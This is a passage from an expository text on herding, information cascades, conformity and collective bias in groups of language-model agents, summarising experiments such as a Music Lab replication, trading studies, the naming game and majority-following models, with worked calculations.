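Bito and colleagues also examined whether the two kinds of influence work differently inside the larger Llama 3.1. A model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these lists just before the model began its answer, once with the named-ballot sentence and once with the secret-ballot sentence, and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is the direction in which the sentence about publicity shifts the model's internal activity. They did the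 same for the sentence about having seen the room, and compared the two directions by the cosine of the angle between them.

In roughly the first 25 layers the cosine was below zero, meaning that the two sentences pushed the activity in somewhat opposed directions. The directions quickly converged in the last five layers, probably because both sentences led to the same kind of output. The researchers suggest that two mechanisms may produce the same outward conformity. But a sentence about ballots and one about wall colours would push a model's activity in different directions even if neither concerned conformity. A stronger test would check whether several differently worded sentences about an audience share one direction, and several about other people's knowledge share another.

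### Are the models playing a part?

In a story about a fruit bowl, mentioning a named ballot or a performance review hints that the character is under pressure. A model that has learned from novels, office anecdotes and psychology textbooks can predict what such a character does next. It may then conform by voting for the banana because the prompt describes a conformist's situation, much as an actor would when playing the part.

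Human experiments have the same problem when subjects guess what the researcher hopes to see. Economists call this an experimenter demand effect, and *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists minimising it as a basic principle of experimental design. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) objects more broadly that researchers interpret changes in a model's text as psychological effects when the prompt's design could explain them.

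The objection is strongest where the prompt supplies the motive. For *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) gave agents a private opinion against some policy, such as a return to the office, and told them that they wanted to fit in. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of the agents failed to voice opposition in the group discussion. The rates were still 52% to 92% after YS removed the wish to fit in and the suggestion that everyone else agreed, so the instruction was not the whole cause. But the agents still had an assigned secret opinion to act out, and the scoring counted neutral remarks as conformity. The rates also did not differ significantly between a mild hint by peers and an order from the top, which is odd if the agents were responding to pressure.

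This objection applies less to the colour experiment. Its prompts don't mention evaluation or a wish to belong, and in the versions with real groups, such as AI and human participants, the researchers gave each model its true identity to avoid role-playing. A model might still recognise a famous type of psychology experiment. But it didn't reproduce the ally effect, which is at least as famous, as it should have if it were simply reproducing how people behave in such experiments.

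The usual reply to the objection is that deployed agents' prompts contain such cues too. A bank's prompts may include colleagues' names and job titles, and a warning that a manager will review each decision. If an agent approves the bakery's loan because its prompt reads like a story about a timid junior analyst, the bank loses as much money as it would if the agent had genuinely deferred.

This reply is sound about the risk, but it doesn't show that models have a motive to be accepted, and it holds only if real prompts contain cues like those in the experiments. The remedy also depends on the cause of the conformity. If one sentence produces it, deleting that sentence may be enough, while a general tendency to defer would survive rewording. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing many phrasings, hiding the cue in a realistic file, and adding irrelevant text of the same length as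 a control. The control is necessary because irrelevant text can itself change the results. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant material to their prompts, the influence of the order in which reports appeared fell by more than half in two models.

### What the tests leave open

On present evidence, "mindless" fits some models on some tests. It describes how Llama 3.2 and phi4 treat copies, how Qwen3.8-27B treats track records, and how a set of open models responds to group colours when answering at once. It is a poor description of GPT-6 Sol's use of track records, or of the nine models that weighed advisers of stated reliability. No model has taken all of these tests, so we don't know whether a model that handles reliability well would also ignore a colour.

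These experiments also omit the simplest test of mindlessness, which is to tell the model that a unanimous majority is guessing. The legal scenario came closest, but its advisers were right 55% of the time, so their answers carried a little information. A bank could run the test on its own panel by telling an agent that a coin toss had produced the other four verdicts. If the agent still shifted towards those verdicts, it could not be responding to evidence about the loan.

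## Herding and information cascades

A group can settle on a wrong answer even when every member weighs the evidence correctly. Two papers from 1992 showed how, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. Both describe people who decide in turn, seeing what earlier people chose but not what they knew. Two matching choices can then be enough to start an information cascade.

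### How sound reasoning produces a wrong cascade

Suppose a bank's agents vote in turn on a loan, and half of all such loans are sound. Each agent has checked a different source, and its private finding, "good" or "bad", is right two times in three. Each agent sees the earlier votes but not the earlier findings. By Bayes' rule, a good finding doubles the odds that the loan is sound and a bad one halves them. An agent left with even odds tosses a coin.

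1. The first agent has only its own finding, so it approves if the finding is good and refuses if it is bad. Its vote reveals the finding to everyone.
2. Suppose it approves. If the second agent's finding is also good, it approves too. If the finding is bad, the two cancel out and the agent tosses a coin.
3. Suppose the second agent approves as well. This vote is weaker evidence than the first, because it may have come from the coin. The second agent would approve a sound loan with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, and an unsound one with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Its vote therefore multiplies the odds by only 5/4. With the first vote's factor of 2, the odds are 2.5 to 1 that the loan is sound.
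4. If the third agent's finding is bad, the odds fall to 1.25 to 1. They still favour approval, so it approves whatever it found.
5. The fourth agent can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third vote. It is in the same position as the third agent and also approves, and so does everyone after it.

If the first two votes differ, they cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one side leads by two votes.

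When the loan is sound, the first two votes are both approvals with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9, and both refusals with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they split and the process restarts. The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore

(2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%.

The calculation for an unsound loan is the same with the votes reversed. A lone agent would be wrong 33% of the time, so the group is only slightly more accurate, and adding a hundredth or thousandth member doesn't improve it further. A majority vote of 11 independent voters with the same individual accuracy would be wrong only 12% of the time.

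Each agent in this example makes the choice most likely to be right given what it knows. The third agent, holding a bad finding, has a 56% chance of being right if it approves and 44% if it refuses. The group fails because choices like this one, though best for each voter, hide findings that later agents could have used.

The exact figure depends on the assumption that agents flip a coin when the odds are even. If they followed their own finding instead, the second vote would be as informative as the first, and only one cascade in five would be wrong.

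A cascade is also easy to overturn because it rests on so little evidence. If an agent has a source that is right 80% of the time, a bad finding from that source divides the odds by 4, which leaves them below even no matter how many approvals came before. Publishing the findings along with the votes would prevent cascades. The danger is greater if agents treat every vote as independent evidence, as some models do with copied reports. After ten approvals, they would put the odds at about 1,000 to 1 instead of 2.5 to 1.

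### Forty-eight unknown songs

The best-known experiment on herding among people is Music Lab, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. Participants could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands on a website. Some saw nothing about other people's choices. The rest belonged to one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Since every world had the same songs and began with no downloads, differences between them showed how much success depended on early choices. Popularity was more unequal and less predictable in these worlds than among participants who saw no download counts, especially when the site listed the songs in order of downloads.

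In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. They used an AI music generator to write 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned which ones were popular. Each agent received an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It saw the 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised that song's count before the next agent's turn.

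For each model, the researchers ran 17 worlds:

- one independent world, in which 1,440 agents saw no counts;
- eight worlds with weak influence, in which 720 agents each saw the counts next to titles in random order;
- eight worlds with strong influence, in which 720 agents each saw the counts and the most recommended songs came first.

All 13 models herded under both kinds of influence. To measure how far, the researchers compared each song's share of recommendations in a world with its share in the independent world, using a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

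divergence = sum over all songs of share × log(share / independent share).

The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares match. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the humans' under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

The measure grows faster than the change it describes, so these multiples don't mean that agents were nine times as likely to follow the crowd. Suppose two songs are equally popular in the independent world. If influence moves the split to 60:40, the divergence is 0.02. At 80:20 it is 0.19, nearly ten times as large, although the shares have moved only three times as far. The measure also rises sharply when a song that hardly anyone chose independently becomes popular. Models had more such songs because their independent choices were more concentrated than people's, and this may have inflated the comparison.

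A second, simpler measure of unpredictability gives a smaller gap between models and people. It is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same kind of influence, taken over all songs and pairs of worlds. Models that reason before answering were only modestly more unpredictable than people, while the others were more than twice as unpredictable. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

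The weakest models mostly repeated whatever the first few agents happened to like. The table shows how well a song's share in the independent world predicted its share under strong influence, and how well its share among the first 30 agents under strong influence predicted its share among all later ones. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction.

| Population | Correlation with independent share | Correlation with first 30 agents' choices |
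|---|---|---|
| People | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Models that scored higher on a general index of ability diverged less from independent judgement. The rank correlation between ability and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and a less certain −0.55 under weak influence. Capable models also differ from weak ones in size and training, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains the result.

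Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether each world's song ranking moved closer to the independent ranking over time, by comparing the earlier and later halves of its recommendations. The later ranking was closer in 15 of the 16 human worlds. With weak influence, for example, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among the models, some worlds moved closer and others moved away, and under strong influence the average change was near zero. This result matters most for the models that herded heavily, because the others had stayed close to the independent ranking and had little room to improve. The experiment stopped after 720 agents per world, and a longer run might have shown some recovery.

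Hashemi and colleagues warn that the human figures are only a qualitative benchmark. People listened to different songs, chose how many to sample and downloaded the ones they liked, while agents read lyrics, always sampled four songs and made recommendations. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, and only a human version of the new experiment would settle the matter. The true gap may also be larger than it appears, because people tended to choose songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, and most models didn't. Some of the human herding under strong influence may therefore have been a response to position instead of popularity.

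It is also unclear how much of this herding was a mistake. Choosing a popular song is not in itself an error, and an agent that has seen only titles has good reason to look at what others recommended. The researchers call the results "runaway cascades", but the agents held no private evidence of known quality, so the experiment can't show that they ignored such evidence. In every population, songs that did well in the independent world still tended to do better.

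A limit like the one of four songs matters more for a bank. Suppose its agents choose four of 48 loan applications to read in full, and the list shows how many earlier agents recommended each one. Sound applications near the bottom may go unread, leaving later agents no judgement to correct. When the researchers let agents read 12 songs instead of four, herding decreased but did not disappear.

### Traders that ignored the crowd

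Laboratory trading experiments gave almost the opposite result. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated a 2009 experiment, replacing the original 32 finance professionals in London with four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.

The traders deal in an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades, the current price and a private signal, which is white or blue. A white signal means a 70% chance that the asset is worth 100, and a blue signal means a 70% chance that it is worth 0. Traders state whether they would buy, sell or stay out on each signal. Anyone who makes the same choice for both is ignoring the signal.

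In the first version of the experiment, a computer adjusts the price to reflect everything that earlier trades reveal, so traders have no reason to herd. If past trades imply an 80% chance that the asset is worth 100, the price is 80. A trader with a white signal should value the asset at 90 and buy, and one with a blue signal should value it at 63 and sell. The price already includes the trend, however strong it is, so the decision to buy or sell should depend only on the trader's private signal.

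In the second version, the computer sets prices on the assumption that the traders may know nothing, so it moves the price too little. After a run of purchases, the asset can be worth more than its price even to a trader with a blue signal, who can then expect to profit by herding and buying too.

| Share of decisions | Professionals, full price changes | Models, full price changes | Professionals, small price changes | Models, small price changes |
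|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought on white and sold on blue | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Gave the same order to buy or sell on both signals | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Did so in the direction of the majority | about 5% | 0% | about 6% | 0% |
| Herding would have paid | 0% | 0% | 40% | 37% |

The models never followed the majority in either version. When they ignored their signal, they traded against the trend.

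In a revised version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) also report a third setting, the 1992 cascade model, in which the price never moves. A trader in this setting should ignore its own signal once earlier trades in one direction outnumber those in the other by two. Herding was the best choice in 38% of decisions, but the models followed their own signals more than 99% of the time.

The models avoided cascades by neglecting the evidence in earlier trades, not by judging it well. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw four purchases and one sale at a price of 62. It sold because it reasoned that a blue signal made the asset worth 30 on average. The earlier trades raised that value to 83, so it should have bought. About 63% of the models' explanations valued the asset from the signal alone. These explanations may not reflect how the models really decided, but they are consistent with the models'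 trades. Llama 3 referred to the market's history more often than the other models did, and it didn't herd either.

The models began to herd once the researchers added a notice to the prompt whenever herding was optimal. In the version with small price changes, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's play money.

Ignoring other traders may still have been better for the market. In simulations of 100 trading periods, prices converged on the asset's true value when every trader followed its own signal. When traders herded whenever it was profitable, prices usually converged sooner, but in a few runs a cascade began on wrong signals and the price stayed far from that value. As in the 1992 model, individual gain conflicts with shared information, because traders who ignore one another give up profit but leave better evidence in the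 price.

The models did show some human habits. Their decisions hardly changed when green stood for good news and red for bad. When the colours were reversed, they bought on bad news or sold on good in a quarter of their decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made these errors, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet traded much as before. The errors probably came from the usual meanings of the colours in human text, so a model can pick up a human association without a human tendency to herd.

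### Why songs and trades gave different results

The age of the models is not a good explanation. The trading models were older than most of the models in the song study, where the weaker models herded most. But no model was in both studies, so the remaining explanations are conjectures.

The private information differed greatly between the trading and song experiments. A trader's signal came with a number, 0.7, which a model could multiply by 100 to get a usable answer. The earlier trades were harder to use, because a model had to infer that a purchase probably meant a white signal. With the songs, the counts were the only numbers next to the titles, and the agent had no information of stated reliability to weigh against them. Both results would follow if models rely on whichever evidence is easiest to turn into an answer. This would also fit Zhong and colleagues' finding that models took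 account of advisers when the prompt gave the advisers' reliability as a percentage.

The form of the question may also have mattered. Asking what an agent would do on a white signal and then on a blue one draws attention to the signal and encourages a different answer for each. This could explain part of the contrast with the songs, but not why the models herded less than the professionals, who were asked in the same form.

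Popularity also had different effects in the two tasks. In the first trading version, buying raised the asset's price, which discouraged the next buyer, whereas recommending a song made it more prominent and never made it less attractive. The trading sessions were also short, at eight rounds, although Hansen and Lee found no herding when they extended the version with small price changes to 20 rounds.

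Researchers could test the first explanation by changing the information the agents get. If it is right, herding should fall when the song agents get a quality score of known reliability and rise when the traders get a vague written tip instead of percentages.

The trading results are also an uncertain guide to real markets. Haoyang Liu, who discussed the paper at a conference organised partly by the Dallas Federal Reserve, noted in slides that the human data are from before 2009. Liu also noted that AI companies hire finance professionals to help train their models, and that these professionals may have taught the models not to herd. *Machine Spirits* (2026), another study of simulated asset markets, suggests that trading experiments may look reassuring because the agents in them were too alike. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, every market consisted of copies of one model.

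### Predicting a cascade from one agent

If the response to a crowd depends so much on the situation, researchers can measure it in the situation they care about. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tried this on simulated social networks of 1,000 agents. A few randomly chosen agents began by sharing a political post. The other agents learned how many of the accounts they followed supported it, then decided whether to share it. An agent that declined could decide again each time another account it followed shared the post.

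Before predicting anything, the researchers put the same question to a single agent 200 times for each combination of contacts and sharers, up to 155 contacts. That took about two million queries per post. If f₁ is the probability that the agent shares when one contact has done so, f₂ the probability when two have, and so on, the chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

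An agent with a 10% chance of sharing a post at each step has a 41% chance of sharing it within five steps. Repeated exposure can therefore spread a post that most agents would decline to share at any one step.

The researchers could use these measurements and the pattern of connections to predict how far a post would spread and how many initial sharers it needed to reach most of the network. The predictions failed when the researchers used only the fraction of an agent's contacts who had shared the post. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the same fraction, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

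The error was largest on networks where a few agents have very many contacts. On those networks, a forecast based on the average response had posts spreading widely from almost no initial sharers, but in the full simulation between 6% and 15% of agents had to share a post initially for that to happen. The wording of the post also affected sharing. When one of three contacts had shared, agents passed on a post about the right to own a gun 82% of the time, and the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

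Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that the agreement between forecast and simulation is less surprising than it sounds, because their agents had no memory and knew only what the researchers had measured. All the agents ran on one small model, with a prompt that described a user trying to maximise engagement. "Information cascade" also has a looser meaning here than in the 1992 papers. The agents had no private evidence about the posts, so the study explains how sharing spreads, not how a group comes to believe something false. A bank could still use the method, but it would have to test an agent with the numbers of earlier votes it will see in use, because the agent's response to one approval out of two may differ from its response to ten out of twenty.

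### Crowding without copying

Liu also asked what would count as private information for an AI trader, since almost everything it can read is public. Agents that read the same news might all make the same trade without watching one another. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) studied a simple case of this problem called the minority game. In each round, an odd number of players choose side A or side B at the same time. Those on the less crowded side gain a point and the others lose one, so if a shared rule leads every player to the same side, they all lose. The game grew out of a puzzle about a bar that is worth visiting only when most people stay at home.

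Eleven agents played 100 rounds, and the researchers analysed the last 50. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the rest on a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All of them saw which side had won the previous three rounds. The table gives the stronger model's average advantage in points per round, next to two predictions. One is for the case where the stronger agents all follow the same rule, and the other is for the case where they split between the sides as well as possible.

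| Stronger agents among the 11 | Measured advantage | Predicted if they act alike | Predicted if they divide well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The results match the first prediction. The reasoning behind it is that a strong player profits by spotting which side the weaker ones lean towards and choosing the other. The weaker agents leaned only slightly, picking their favoured side an estimated 54% of the time, while a stronger agent picked its own side 74% of the time. Subtracting the choices for one side from those for the other leaves a net pull of about 0.08 per weaker agent and 0.47 per stronger one. If f is the stronger agents' share of the players, the two pulls balance when

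0.08 × (1 − f) = 0.47 × f,

which gives f = 14%, or between one and two players out of 11. Beyond that point, the stronger agents themselves make their side the crowded one.

Eleven players choosing sides by coin toss would each lose about 0.25 points per round on average, because the larger side always loses. A group made up entirely of the weaker model lost about the same, 0.26, while one made up entirely of the stronger model lost 0.40.

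Chong and colleagues call this herding, but it is closer to correlated error, in which similar programs draw the same conclusion from the same history. The agents couldn't see one another's current choices, so they had nobody to follow. The evidence is also weak because it comes from one pair of models and at most three runs per mixture, and the lone strong agent's advantage could be due to chance. The loss with six strong agents may not depend on their predicting the others' choices, because six of 11 agents form a majority whenever they agree.

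The researchers then gave each agent a private random number every round, which it could use like a coin toss. With six strong agents, the correlation between their choices fell from 0.25 to 0.09, but few of their choices followed the number, and they still did worse than the weaker agents. Even agents that could randomize perfectly would need to adjust how often they did it to the number of rivals, since a lone strong agent gives up its advantage by choosing at random, and a group of six avoids losses only by choosing at random often.

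## Collective bias in large populations of agents

Collective bias is a lean in a group's outcome that the members do not show, or show less, when asked alone. It is more regular than a cascade, where the outcome depends on chance and the same agents might approve a loan in one run and refuse it in the next. A single group can settle on one of two equal options without any bias, so researchers have to run many identical groups and check whether they favour one option more often than single agents do.

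### The naming game

Most of the evidence comes from the naming game, which researchers use to study how conventions form without anyone in charge. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents, all running on the same model:

1. Software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a short list, such as the letters Q and M, without seeing the other's choice.
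2. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
3. Each agent's next prompt lists its last five rounds, including what it chose, what its partner chose and the score.
4. Software picks another pair, and the game continues until the whole group uses one name.

The prompt describes a two-player game and doesn't mention a larger group. The agents never learn how popular a name is overall, and they earn nothing for general agreement. The groups still settled on a single name with all four models the researchers tried.

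A bank could run this game by accident. Suppose its agents pass files to one another and need a common label for firms like the bakery. "Seasonal" and "unstable" might both fit, but later agents will probably treat a firm labeled "unstable" more harshly.

Since no name is better than another, each should win about equally often over many runs. Ashery and colleagues asked individual agents with no history to choose between Q and M thousands of times, and none of the four models showed a preference larger than chance could explain. Yet groups of agents running on each model settled on M more often than on Q. The order of the letters can't explain this, because the software shuffled the list every time.

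Individual agents had some biases from the start. When the list contained the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, but individual agents already chose A far more often than any other letter.

### How neutral agents produce a biased group

Among agents running on Llama 3.1, the lean towards M emerged over the first three turns. On its first turn, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time. On its second, it nearly always repeated its name after a match and switched to its partner's name after a mismatch. Neither habit depends on which letter is involved, so M's share stayed close to half, at 48.7%. On the third turn, it rose to 56.3%.

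Most of that rise comes from agents that have failed twice. Suppose an agent plays M and meets Q, then switches to Q and meets M. It now plays M, its latest partner's name, 85% of the time. An agent with the opposite history follows its latest partner and plays Q only 45% of the time, though nothing in the rules justifies the difference. The 56.3% is an average over eight equally likely histories, and these two account for almost four-fifths of the lean toward M. The lean then grows, because agents that meet M more often also match on M more often, and a match makes them stick with it.

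The agents were therefore neutral when tested with an empty history, but each had a bias that appeared after certain histories. Collective bias can arise from ordinary interactions between such agents, but it is hard to screen for. With two names and a memory of five rounds, an agent can be in 1,365 different states, and a standard bias test examines only one of them.

### Biases that groups amplify, create or reverse

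In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured a model's response to each of those states, then simulated groups by drawing each choice from the stored probabilities. This made it practical to study much larger groups, and the simulations closely matched results from live agents. The study covered GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and two other models, and replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words, most of them socially loaded.

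In groups of 24, interaction sometimes amplified a bias that single agents already had. For example, single Llama 3.1 agents favoured "Mexican" over "American", and groups settled on "Mexican" more often than single agents chose it. Single GPT-4o agents were close to neutral between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African". Single Llama 3.1 agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but interaction reversed this preference in groups of six or more.

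A simpler model of the game, in which each agent has a fixed lean, predicts only the amplification. The other two effects depend on how agents respond to their history, which differs between models. When the options were "her" and "his", single agents behaved almost identically across the four models, but groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two.

These words are only labels that an agent picks to match its partner, so a group that settles on "African" has not formed a view of Africans. The experiment doesn't show that the group would treat anyone differently. Flint and colleagues call the effect "misalignment", but they mean a mismatch between a group and its own members, not a departure from human values.

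Larger groups were more predictable. The table shows how often GPT-4o groups that reached agreement settled on "African" rather than "White".

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

Condorcet's arithmetic gives a rough idea of why. Suppose each agent independently picks one word 55% of the time, and the group adopts whichever word is ahead after one round. The favoured word will win in 57% of groups of three, 84% of groups of 101 and 99.9% of groups of 1,001. A few lucky matches can make either word win in a small group, but luck averages out as the group grows, so the agents' shared preference decides the outcome more often. This is also why a large panel of independent voters is reliable when its members are mostly right, but consistently biased when they share a bias.

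The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", to roughly 10,000, for another model with "Black" and "White". However, large Llama 3.1 groups often failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

A small pilot test could easily mislead a bank. Over many runs, the answers from three GPT-4o agents would split about 60:40, which looks like a mild bias, but 1,000 such agents would give the same answer almost every time. Baronchelli, who worked on both studies, recommends testing a range of group sizes, according to his university, City St George's.

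### Did the models already know the game?

The naming game has long been studied, and these models were probably trained on the published research. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may be reproducing known results. They gave 14 models the game's rules and asked what the setup resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a name after a match. Fewer, though still many, predicted that play would converge on one name.

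In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that the models misunderstood the game. When asked, every model they tested said it was playing against one opponent. An agent that believed this and kept using its first successful name would hinder agreement across the population, since different pairs would settle on different names.

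The objection somewhat weakens the claim that agents invent conventions on their own. It weakens the claim of collective bias much less, because knowledge that groups converge doesn't determine whether they converge on Q or M. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q for M after everyone had agreed on Q, although the models recommended staying with a name that works.

### Following a majority that everyone can see

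De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (2026), studied groups in which every agent sees everyone's current choice, unlike the naming game, where agents see only their own partners' choices. Half of the group starts with one option and half with the other. Software then picks an agent at random, shows it a list of the other agents and the option each supports, and asks which it wants to support. The agents have no memory of earlier turns, and the options are meaningless letters.

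The state of the group is a number,

m = (supporters of the first option − supporters of the second) / all agents,

which is 0 for an even split, 0.2 for a 60:40 split and 1 when everyone supports the first option. An earlier version of the paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), gives the details of the fit. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent picked the first option closely followed

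P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The function tanh is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1 as the first option gains support. The fitted number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly an agent tends to adopt the majority's option. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random.

The turning point is β = 1. If 60 of 100 agents support the first option, an agent with β = 1 picks it about 60% of the time, so on average the split stays the same. An agent with β = 3 picks it 77% of the time, so the majority grows. When β is below 1, majorities shrink back towards an even split. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the average direction of the others.

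In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 runs, and those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, the majority force weakened as the group grew. Unanimity became practically unreachable beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no such limit in groups of up to 1,000.

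*Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release from the researchers' university on AlphaGalileo, compares these limits with the maximum of 150 to 200 people in a human group that can socialise effectively without rigid rules. The comparison is loose, since picking a letter from a list is much easier than maintaining a relationship.

More capable models followed the majority more strongly here, whereas larger models in the BenchForm experiments were generally better at resisting a wrong majority. The two results are compatible because a capable model could work out the right answers to BenchForm's questions, while an agent choosing between two meaningless letters can base its choice only on the list.

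These experiments deliberately removed bias to measure conformity. Most models were slightly biased towards one letter, so the researchers swapped the letters' roles at random to cancel the bias. Swapping didn't work for "yes" and "no" because the bias towards "yes" was too strong.

### When conformity outweighs preference

Bias returns in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026). The procedure was the same, but the letters gave way to 100 pairs of opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" or "cats" and "dogs". Nine models took part, in groups of 50 copies each. The equation needed one more number:

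P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1].

The new number, h, is the agents' own bias. It is positive if they lean towards the first option and negative if they lean towards the second. An agent is undecided when m = −h, so an agent with h = 0.2 is equally likely to pick either option when the others are split 60:40 against the one it favours.

A group can stay on the side its members disfavour because each agent sees a large majority there, and the pull of that majority outweighs the agent's own lean. Suppose β = 2 and 90 of 100 agents support the disfavoured option, so that m = −0.8. With h = 0.2, the next agent picks the favoured option with probability

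½[tanh(2 × (−0.8 + 0.2)) + 1] = 8%.

That is less than the 10% who support it now, so on average the minority shrinks. With h = 0.4, the probability is 17%, and the minority grows until it takes over.

To find where one case turns into the other, look for states that reproduce themselves on average. They satisfy

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

With β = 2 and h = 0.2, the equation has three solutions for m, at about 0.98, −0.43 and −0.87. The middle one is a tipping point. If more than about 72% of the agents support the disfavoured option (m below −0.43), the group drifts to about 94% support for it and stays there. If fewer do, the group returns to the option its members favour.

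As h increases, the tipping point and the disfavoured state move closer together, and at the threshold they merge. At that point the curve tanh[β(m + h)] just touches the line m, so its slope is 1:

β(1 − m²) = 1.

For β = 2 this gives m = −0.707. Putting that value into the equation for self-reproducing states gives

h = 0.707 − 0.881/2 = 0.27,

where 0.881 is the number whose tanh is 0.707. A group with β = 2 can therefore remain on the disfavoured side if |h| is below about 0.27.

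That preference is fairly strong, since an agent with β = 2 and h = 0.27 picks its favoured option 74% of the time in an evenly divided group. Stronger conformity can hold back even stronger preferences. With β = 3, the threshold rises to 0.43, where an agent in an evenly divided group picks its favoured option 93% of the time.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell below the threshold for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test the prediction, De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 pairs per model. The threshold correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed on the disfavoured side from those on which they returned to the favoured side.

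Gemma 3 27B gives an example of each. When the choice was between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", evenly divided groups always moved to self-identification, but groups that started with 90% support for biological sex classification almost always stayed with it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups moved to renewable energy from every starting point.

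An evenly divided group moved toward the answer its members favoured. Conformity kept a group on the other answer only when something else had put it there. Planted agents that never change their answer can move a group to the disfavoured answer, and it may stay there after they leave. A run of early errors might have the same effect in a small group.

The percentages also give only the share of opinion pairs for which a group could get stuck, not how often one would. As in the naming game, "misalignment" means a conflict with the agents' own leaning, so a group of agents that prefer cats but get stuck on dogs would count.

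### Do large groups agree or fall apart?

The naming game suggests that large groups settle on one option with near certainty, whereas the first majority-following experiments suggest that they can't agree at all. These results appear to conflict mainly because the agents see different information. In the naming game, an agent's prompt contains its last five rounds, whether the group has ten members or 10,000. In the other experiments, the prompt lists the whole group, so it grows with every added member. Flint and colleagues also regard the two settings as fundamentally different.

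Agents appear to have more trouble detecting small majorities in longer lists. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement and found that agents followed a 75:25 majority perfectly at every group size, but responded less to slight majorities as the list grew. These groups start evenly divided, so they can only reach agreement by building on a slight majority. The limit on group size would then come from models' difficulty reading long lists rather than from a weaker tendency to conform.

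The experiments also define agreement differently. De Marzo and colleagues required every agent to choose the same option. By their formula, this needs a majority force above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. A group of 1,000 with a majority force of 3 would fall short, although about 997 of its members would typically choose the same option. That group would meet the standard used by Flint and colleagues, who counted a group as agreed once 98% of recent pairs had matched. The difference in definitions doesn't explain every case, because some models' majority force fell below 1 in larger groups, and no lasting majority can form below that level.

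Newer models may not have the problem at these sizes. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues varied the group from 20 to 500 agents with three of their models. As the groups grew, the majority force stayed level or rose slightly, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. If that holds more widely, larger groups would get stuck somewhat more easily on the side their agents disfavour.

### Prejudice among simple programs

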